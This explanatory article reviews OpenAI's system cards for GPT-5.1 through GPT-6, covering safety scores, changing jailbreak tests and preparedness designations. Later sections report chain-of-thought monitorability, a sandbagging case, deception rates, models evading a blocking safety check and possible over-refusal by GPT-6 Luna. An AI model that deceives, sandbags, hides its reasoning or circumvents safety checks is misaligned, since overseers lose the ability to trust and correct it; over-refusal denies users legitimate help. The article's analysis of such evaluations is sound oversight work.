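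OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, starting with paying users. Like GPT-5, it was a system of several models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the launch announcement, describes three options:

| Name in ChatGPT | What it does | Name in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Answers quickly, but can reason first when a question seems hard | gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Always a reasoning model, but varies how long it reasons | gpt-5.1 |
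| GPT-5.1 Auto | Routes each message to Instant or Thinking | None |

GPT-5.1 Thinking varied its reasoning time more than GPT-5 Thinking did. Across a representative range of ChatGPT tasks, it was about twice as fast on the fastest tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest.

The change to Instant matters more for interpreting the safety results because GPT-5.1 Instant, unlike gpt-5-main, sometimes reasons. An improvement over the October default may therefore come from better training or from extra reasoning on the test prompts. OpenAI does not report how often the model reasoned during the tests, so readers cannot separate the two.

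It also meant that two components now decided whether a message needed reasoning. Auto chose between the models, and Instant could then make a similar choice itself. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a blog post with the same title as the document, Willison found this more confusing than GPT-5's routing. The review *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* asks whether deciding when to think wasn't already Auto's job.

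### Gains and regressions in GPT-5.1

The November addendum is only a few pages long. It covers disallowed content, jailbreaks and requests with images, and OpenAI refers readers to the August card for most of the safeguards. It includes no results for factual errors, sycophancy, deception or conflicting instructions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 Instant recovered the accuracy that the default model lost in October.

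The table pairs each GPT-5.1 model with its immediate predecessor.

| Test (not_unsafe, higher is better) | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | October 3 default | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Violent crime | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.862 | 0.918 |
| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
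| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Violence | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Sexual content | 0.906 | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
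| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.850 | 0.976 |

OpenAI describes the disallowed content results as comparable to those of the GPT-5 predecessors, which is reasonable for GPT-5.1 Instant. That model scored higher than the October default in seven of the thirteen content categories and lower in five, and it was much harder to jailbreak. It also scored higher than the August 15 version in every category.

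Its two largest declines, however, were on the mental health and emotional reliance tests that OpenAI had introduced the month before, and they reversed part of the October improvement. The share of unsafe responses on the mental health test more than doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%, though OpenAI calls this decline slight. On the emotional reliance test, the share roughly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

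GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than gpt-5-thinking in ten of the thirteen categories. OpenAI acknowledges "light regressions" on harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content, and separately mentions emotional reliance. If "sexual content" includes the category for minors, that wording covers the largest declines. But it doesn't distinguish the 0.011 drop in the score for ordinary sexual content from the 0.052 drop for content involving minors, which more than doubled the rate of unsafe responses in that category.

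Other declines appear only in the table. The most notable is in self-harm instructions, where unsafe responses rose from 2.1% to 5.0%. OpenAI's paragraph on self-harm and suicide discusses only early measurements from live use, which had improved, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI also doesn't comment on the lower scores for violence and violent crime.

The tests that combine text and images show a similar pattern. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on self-harm fell from 0.976 to 0.936 and says it is working on this, but it doesn't mention that GPT-5.1 Instant's score in the same category fell from 0.975 to 0.960.

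For the three most sensitive subjects, OpenAI also measured undesirable responses during A/B tests, in which it gives some users the new model and compares their conversations with those of others. These results sometimes differ from the offline scores:

| Subject | GPT-5.1 Instant in live use, compared with the October 3 default | GPT-5.1 Thinking in live use, compared with gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
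| Mental health | Slightly better, low confidence | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Worse, low confidence | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No change, low confidence | Better, low confidence |

Only one of the six results has high statistical confidence, because undesirable responses are very rare and the tests were small. That one result conflicts with GPT-5.1 Thinking's offline score on emotional reliance, which fell from 0.812 to 0.785.

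Both can be correct. OpenAI explains that its offline tests are typically very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly and the new model has to correct the problem. GPT-5.1 Thinking may have been less likely to cause a problem in ordinary use and slightly worse at recovering from one. But OpenAI gives no rates for the live results, so readers cannot tell how large any of the changes were.

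### Severe risks without scores

OpenAI covers severe risks in one paragraph, where it says it continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology and chemistry and to apply the corresponding safeguards. The High designation had formally covered only gpt-5-thinking in August, but in November OpenAI applied it to "GPT-5.1" without distinguishing between the models. The designation therefore appears to include Instant, which could now reason.

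OpenAI says it evaluated near-final versions of the GPT-5.1 models for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement and found that the models "do not have a plausible chance of reaching a High threshold". It gives no scores and does not name the tests, so readers cannot check the conclusion. It still disclosed more than it did for GPT-5-Codex in September, when it left out self-improvement altogether.

The conclusion is plausible. GPT-5 had been well below High on the cyber range, and *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* finds no clear change from GPT-5 in the published capability benchmarks, apart from one coding test. The review considers the short addendum disappointing but understandable if OpenAI is very confident that capabilities improved only marginally. Its concern is that if a new version number is expected to come with laborious safety documentation, a company could avoid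 the work by releasing the same model as a dated update.

OpenAI's record shows that version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model's safety behaviour has changed. According to the review, it changed much more between the August 15 and October 3 versions, both called GPT-5, than between the October version and GPT-5.1.

### One model, two sets of scores

Both addenda include OpenAI's measurements of the August 15 and October 3 versions, taken a short time apart. Many of the scores differ between the addenda, although the models should not have changed.

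| Test (not_unsafe) | August 15 version, October addendum | August 15 version, November addendum | October 3 version, October addendum | October 3 version, November addendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |
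| Non-violent crime | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.807 |
| Violent crime | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.834 | 0.862 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.966 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.978 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Hate | 0.780 (threatening), 0.800 (non-violent) | 0.740 | 0.791 (threatening), 0.853 (non-violent) | 0.806 |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 0.926 to 0.967 in four categories | 0.683 overall | 0.957 to 0.981 in four categories | 0.850 overall |

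Small differences are unsurprising, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the grader's judgement can vary too. The change in the August 15 version's mental health score, from 0.273 to 0.251, could easily be due to chance.

Chance cannot explain the 18-point rise in the August 15 version's score on emotional reliance. OpenAI reported in October that this test had more than 1,000 conversations, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The category kept its name and essentially the same description, but OpenAI may have replaced some of the conversations, changed the grader or revised the policy that the grader applies. It warned in October that the new tests "may evolve over time", but did not say in November that they had.

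Merged categories are another possible cause. The October addendum has separate scores for threatening and non-violent hate, while the November addendum has one score for hate. The October 3 version's combined score of 0.806 lies between its two earlier scores, as an average would. But the August 15 version's combined score of 0.740 is below both of its earlier scores, 0.780 and 0.800, so merging the old tests cannot be the whole explanation.

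The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. OpenAI replaced four category scores with a single overall score, but the August 15 version's overall score of 0.683 cannot be an average of its four earlier scores, which were all between 0.926 and 0.967. New categories could lower the score that far only if the model did very badly on them. Even if it failed every new prompt, those prompts would have to make up more than a quarter of the test.

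A harder test is the more likely explanation, because the other models did worse as well:

| Model | Unsafe responses to jailbreaks, earlier documents | Unsafe responses to jailbreaks, November addendum |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 version | 3.3% to 7.4% | 31.7% |
| October 3 version | 1.9% to 4.3% | 15.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.1% to 0.5% | 2.6% |

For each model, the new failure rate is at least three times its highest earlier category rate. OpenAI may have started using stronger jailbreak techniques or inserting them into harder prompts. OpenAI says in both documents that the prompts come from its disallowed content tests, and it had been replacing the easier of those tests during 2025. It doesn't say whether it also replaced the prompts used in the jailbreak test.

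The extremism test set may also have changed. In November, the models from both generations received four different scores, which are exactly what a set of 90 conversations would produce with 0, 1, 2 and 7 failures. The October 3 version's earlier score of 0.925 is impossible with 90 conversations. Larger sets could produce the same rounded scores, so this is only a clue, but readers have little other evidence.

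More generally, Willison found the November addendum frustrating because it has "vanishingly little detail" about what the Production Benchmarks test beyond the category names. He had to look up the October addendum, which he had missed, to find definitions of the two new categories, and concluded that they were "the ChatGPT Psychosis benchmarks".

The criticism is fair. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the test conversations, which resemble private chats and would be less useful once developers could train on them. But without revealing them, it could give each test set a version number, state how many conversations it contains, and note when the grader or policy changes. Readers could then tell whether a new score reflects a new model or a new test.

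Both addenda show that the October update removed roughly 90% of the unsafe responses on mental health and about 95% of those on emotional reliance, although their starting scores for emotional reliance are very different. Both also show an improvement on jailbreaks.

Other comparisons of the August and October versions differ between the two addenda. In the October addendum, the update cut unsafe responses about self-harm intent by almost half, but in the November addendum both versions score 0.893. For extremism, the October version did slightly worse than the August version in the October addendum and clearly better in the November one.

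## Later cards and revisions, late 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI kept adding to the GPT-5 series until the summer of 2026 and released its first GPT-6 model that September. It documented these models in full cards, updates, addenda and appendices. Some of the later documents explain results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that were puzzling when they first appeared. OpenAI also revised the August 2025 card.

### Cards, updates and addenda

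The table covers five documents from November 2025 to May 2026.

| Model and date | Form | Main comparison | What OpenAI carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 18 November 2025 | Own card | GPT-5.1 Thinking in chat tests; GPT-5-Codex and codex-1 on malware | GPT-5's biological safeguards; codex-1's training against malware |
| GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking, 11 December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | GPT-5's general safety approach and biological safeguards |
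| GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5.2 update | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5's biological safeguards; GPT-5.2 Thinking's cybersecurity training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Own card | GPT-5.2 Thinking in chat tests; GPT-5.2-Codex in several capability tests | GPT-5's biological safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 4 May 2026 | Own card | GPT-5.3 Instant | The safety approach of earlier Instant models |

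Whether OpenAI published a document as a card, an update or an addendum is a poor guide to how much evidence it contains. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers both GPT-5.2 chat models and includes tests of factual errors, deception and prompt injection, none of which appeared in the GPT-5.1 addendum. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a single coding model, its own card. A month later, it documented that model's successor in the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which supplements the GPT-5.2 update.

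Readers may have to trace the evidence for a carried-over safeguard through earlier documents. For GPT-5.2 Thinking's biological safeguards, OpenAI refers readers to the August card, whose accuracy figures for the automated monitors come from the July launch of ChatGPT agent.

The changing baselines also make it hard to compare the coding models across releases. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.2-Codex was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but considered this acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for chat. In its chat tests, it compared the next coding model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model.

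### What the GPT-5.2 update revealed about earlier models

OpenAI estimated from early trials with real users that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive responses 1.6% of the time. It called this slightly lower than GPT-5's rate and significantly lower than GPT-5.1's, which implies that GPT-5.1 had been more deceptive than GPT-5. The November addendum had not included any deception results.

GPT-5.2 Thinking did worse than earlier models when asked about missing images, one of the tests on which gpt-5-thinking had improved most over o3. OpenAI found that this was partly due to prompts with strict answer formats, such as those requiring only a whole number. The model tended to follow the format instead of pointing out that there was no image.

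The update also suggests why jailbreak scores fell so sharply between the October and November addenda. OpenAI disclosed that it had removed the StrongReject examples on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Removing them lowers every model's score even if no model has changed. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, a rate of 5%. If OpenAI removes 800 prompts that every model handles safely, the same 50 failures are now out of 200 prompts, a rate of 25%.

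OpenAI did not say when it first filtered the set. But it compared GPT-5.2 Instant's new score with the one it had published in November for the October 3 default model, which would make little sense unless both scores came from the filtered set. Filtering therefore probably caused the November drop.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and High cybersecurity capability

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. As with biology in 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

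OpenAI based the decision on three tests: professional capture-the-flag challenges, the cyber range, and CVE-Bench, in which a model looks for and exploits real weaknesses in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough.

On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the two models scored 90% and 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The new designation does not reflect a large gain on this test.

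OpenAI's published scores can also understate how close a model is to a threshold, because they count refusals as wrong answers. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on the biology test of tacit knowledge, just below the expert baseline of 80%, but OpenAI noted that it would pass if refusals counted as successes. OpenAI later explained that it counts them this way when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused, or gave only a safe partial answer, on 30% of the questions in that test, so its apparent dip in performance was not a loss of ability.

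### GPT-5.5 Instant and the choice of baseline

OpenAI published separate cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls GPT-5.5 "GPT-5.5 Thinking" to avoid confusion between the two, so OpenAI's documentation has two names for the same model. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

According to a blog summary, 4o4 AI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI generally relies on GPT-5.5's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro and tests Pro separately only where its parallel computation could affect the risks or the safeguards. OpenAI had treated gpt-5-thinking-pro similarly.

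In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI marks which changes from GPT-5.3 Instant are statistically significant. These are the five categories with the largest declines since that model:

| Category (not_unsafe, higher is better) | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.3 Instant | 5.5 Instant | Significant change from 5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | Yes |
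| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 | No |

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two models' results on the same conversations and ignores those where both pass or both fail. If the models are equally safe, each should do better on about half of the remaining conversations. Suppose the new model does worse on 10 of 100 conversations and better on 2, for a net decline of 8 points. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the decline is significant by the usual standard. If it does worse on 24 and better on 16, the net decline is also 8 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

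This is how a 5.1-point fall on sexual content can be statistically significant when a 7.7-point fall on hate is not. The number of conversations in each category also matters, but OpenAI does not give it. Even so, marking the significant results was an improvement on the GPT-5-Codex addendum, in which OpenAI attributed several declines to noise without showing why.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a gradual decline in safety. On sexual content involving minors, the share of unsafe responses rose from 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 19.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant comparable to its predecessor because the difference between the two was not statistically significant. By the rule of thumb used for GPT-5-Codex, a test would need about 480 conversations to detect that difference but about 45 to detect the whole increase.

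These scores are for the model without the product's other protections. OpenAI adds a filter meant to keep graphic erotic content from adult users, and it further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18.

### The first Instant model treated as High

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model it has treated as High in biology and chemistry, and the first it has treated as High in cybersecurity. This appears to conflict with the GPT-5.1 addendum, which seemed to apply the biological designation to both Instant and Thinking.

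Later documents support a narrower reading of the High designation. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to treat GPT-5.2 Thinking as High, as it had done for GPT-5.1 Thinking and gpt-5-thinking, but it did not mention the Instant models there. The statement about GPT-5.5 Instant fits this reading, so the designation probably did not cover the model that answered most ChatGPT messages until May 2026.

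Earlier Instant models may still have had biological safeguards, since OpenAI had protected gpt-5-thinking-mini in 2025 without designating it High. OpenAI explicitly states that it applied both biological and cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI based GPT-5.5 Instant's cybersecurity designation on tests at "xhigh" reasoning effort, although it deployed the model to ChatGPT users at low effort. Even at xhigh, the model scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking. Testing at the higher setting is the cautious choice, since the Preparedness Framework is about what a model could do.

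GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, was not a reasoning model, but by GPT-5.5 Instant the fast model had become one, which OpenAI ran at low effort. In August 2026, OpenAI removed its outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models" from the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

### The withdrawal of automatic routing

On 11 December 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers on its cheaper Go plan to a reasoning model. In a release note reposted by Devicebase, OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". Free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025), which drew on a report by Gizmodo, gave the same reason.

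Choice is at most a partial explanation, because OpenAI could have given free users more choice by making automatic switching optional, as it did for paying users. After a later redesign of the model menu, paying users could turn on "Auto-switch to Thinking" in the settings, according to another release note reposted by Devicebase. The setting was already on for those whose last chat had used Auto.

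The change probably reduced the share of free users who reached a reasoning model, because without automatic switching they had to recognise that a question was hard and then pick Thinking. According to Altman, that share had grown after GPT-5 introduced the router.

The Instant model's results therefore became the relevant ones for most free users, and the Thinking model's mattered only if they selected it. This made the documentation easier to apply than in August 2025, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell how often the router chose each model.

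### One model with adjustable effort

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI took a large step toward combining its fast and reasoning models, a plan it had announced a year earlier. It replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider that sets how much effort the model puts into an answer. Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

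The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* reported that the slider has five settings. Free users could press a Think button to give Luna more time, according to 9to5Mac. In both cases, the same model gives both quick and slower answers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that moving to a higher setting should feel like the model is taking more time, not like switching to another model with a different style.

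OpenAI has therefore carried out part of the plan. A single model can now do the work once divided between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI describes the amount of reasoning as the user's choice, whereas in 2025 the router set it by default. ChatGPT also still has more than one model. In September 2026, OpenAI told users of its voice feature that they could choose between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra for harder questions and set the reasoning effort, using the same controls as in text chats.

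Some automatic switching lasted into the GPT-5.5 generation, when OpenAI's help page still described ChatGPT moving from Instant to Thinking. It is unclear whether any remains for paying users now that they have the slider.

The new design also changed what a safety score describes. In 2025, OpenAI published results for two models without showing how often each one answered. With the new design, it ran its safety tests on each August model at the lowest effort available in ChatGPT, because most people use the models that way, and its severe-risk tests on the same model at the highest.

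This gives the most useful safety scores for everyday use and a cautious estimate of how much the model could help an attacker. Higher settings have no published results on everyday safety. More reasoning usually helps a model follow OpenAI's rules, but in November 2025 GPT-5.1 Thinking scored well below GPT-5.1 Instant in conversations involving delusions or mania.

The names became less precise, too. OpenAI had already released models called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in July, and those versions stayed in use in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer tasks. OpenAI distinguishes the two sets by month. The difference can be large, as the scores on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' use of AI, suggest:

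| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | July version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 44.1 |

Effort settings may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August versions at the lowest setting. Either way, the name "GPT-5.6 Luna" is not enough to identify a score.

OpenAI's disclosures also varied within the GPT-5.6 family, according to the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's assessment, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, found such a summary for Luna but none for Sol or Terra, the other two models in the family.

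### The section added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026

On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after the launch, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 card about the chain of thought of gpt-5-thinking. One part covers monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect important facts about the model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. The other covers controllability, which is the model's ability to change how it reasons when told to.

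The card's original estimate of how often gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, so it is less reliable if the reasoning does not reflect what the model is doing, or if the model can disguise that reasoning.

OpenAI measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some of them, the testers give the model a hint and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the model used it. The score, called g-mean², depends on two rates: how often the monitor catches the behaviour when it is present, and how often it correctly stays silent when it is absent. The squared geometric mean of two rates is their product:

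g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cases and is right 80% of the time when there is nothing to catch scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every case but is never right when there is nothing to catch, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking was more monitorable than o3 on average. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the model's actions or final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The monitor was also gpt-5-thinking, so the results depend partly on how well that model reads reasoning like its own.

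gpt-5-thinking also had low controllability, similar to o3's. For safety this is a good result, because a model that can't easily follow instructions about its reasoning would probably find it harder to hide something there. The new evidence therefore gives some support to the deception estimate from August 2025, although it comes from test environments and not from ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

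OpenAI added a similar section to the GPT-5.2 update on the same day. It found GPT-5.2 Thinking somewhat less monitorable overall than gpt-5-thinking. One of the two largest declines was in detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, but the hint still made it more likely to choose a wrong answer.

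Controllability has since risen sharply. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports how often models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it in alternating upper and lower case. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI's finding of low controllability in gpt-5-thinking therefore may not hold for its successors.

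### Citing a card that changes

The heading of the GPT-5 card still gives 7 August 2025 as its publication date. OpenAI dates the added section at its start, but the card has no change log at the top. Citing the monitorability results as "OpenAI, August 2025" would wrongly suggest that OpenAI published them at launch. The added section also calls the model "GPT-5 Thinking" instead of gpt-5-thinking.

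OpenAI inserted the addition as section 5, so the Preparedness results, which used to follow the outside assessments, are now section 6. Later figures also have new numbers. A reader who follows an older reference to section 5 of the card may find the wrong evidence.

OpenAI dated the section it added to the card in April 2026, but it did not mark its change to the number of hours that outside testers worked. A careful citation should therefore give the date the reader consulted the card and say whether a result comes from the April 2026 section.

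ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, detected a revision to the GPT-5 card's page on 9 September 2026. It found that OpenAI had changed the heading and the links to related articles, but not the substance. Only a comparison of saved versions can show whether a revision changed the card's results, so outside archives can help.

### Change logs and corrections in the GPT-6 Astra card

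OpenAI's practice improved in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a heading for a change log, and the GPT-6 Astra card, published on 3 September, shows one in use. By the end of the month, OpenAI had recorded these changes:

| Date | Change to the GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Explained the limits of its alignment tests, and revised the account of models reasoning about how they will be graded |
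| 22 September | Corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after finding a misconfigured test |
| 22 September | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with results from updated alignment tests |
| 29 September | Added an appendix on "dots", a new agent product built on Astra |

This tells readers much more than the revised GPT-5 card does, but OpenAI gives only the corrected HealthBench scores. Without a saved copy of the earlier version, readers can't see how large the error was or whether it had made Astra look better or worse.

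The appendix for Sol and Luna also changes what the card covers. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, but OpenAI treats Sol and Luna as High, one level lower. It gave them the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card, so a reader needs both documents. As in August 2025, OpenAI inferred some results by comparison. It did not test Luna against the Critical threshold in biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High.

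This appendix covers most of the tests in the main text, including those for factual errors, health and alignment, whereas the GPT-5 card's appendix on smaller models did not. It also shows why one model's results should not be used to judge another. On OpenAI's fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Luna resisted 87.5% of attacks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

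### Why scores from different cards do not match

Through May 2026, OpenAI cautioned that an older model's scores "may vary slightly" from those published at launch. By August, it was warning more strongly, and more accurately, that scores from earlier cards should generally not be considered directly comparable. It repeated this warning for GPT-6 Astra.

Such comparisons can be misleading. On HealthBench Hard, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2% in August 2025, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, scored 36.6 in September 2026. Compared directly, these scores would suggest that OpenAI's models had become almost ten points worse at answering difficult health questions.

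But OpenAI had changed the test in between. By May 2026, OpenAI was using an updated version of HealthBench and adjusting scores for the length of the answers, because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. For HealthBench Hard, the adjustment is:

adjusted score = raw score − 3.92 × (average length in characters − 2,000) / 500

Astra's answers averaged 1,697 characters, and its raw score was 34.2. The length adjustment raises that score by about 2.4 points, to 36.6, so it cannot explain the gap with gpt-5-thinking. The new version of the test is a likelier cause, and shorter answers may also have lowered the raw score. OpenAI's own table instead supports a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 33.1.

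In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" and said that only the name had changed. However, GPT-5.1 Instant's score in that category was 0.938 in November 2025 and 0.844 in the May 2026 table. OpenAI may have updated the model or the grader in the meantime.

Results can differ within a single card, too. One alignment test in the GPT-6 Astra card measures whether a model tries to get around a safety check that has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs in the main text and 7.3% in the September appendix. OpenAI explained in the change log that it had updated some of the tests, and it reran Astra on the new versions. The two GPT-5 addenda of October and November 2025 contained much larger discrepancies and no such explanation.

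### The newest documents

OpenAI has not settled on one form for its documentation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the page that collects its cards, lists a full card for GPT-6 Cyber, an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) show that Terra began rolling out to ChatGPT Work and Codex users on 26 October. Like GPT-5.1, Terra had a new version number but got an addendum instead of its own card.

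Another entry, dated 29 October 2026, is an addendum to the "GPT-6 Luna System Card". Luna's first results appeared in an appendix to the Astra card, and OpenAI then updated the model in October, so it is unclear from the title which earlier document the addendum extends.
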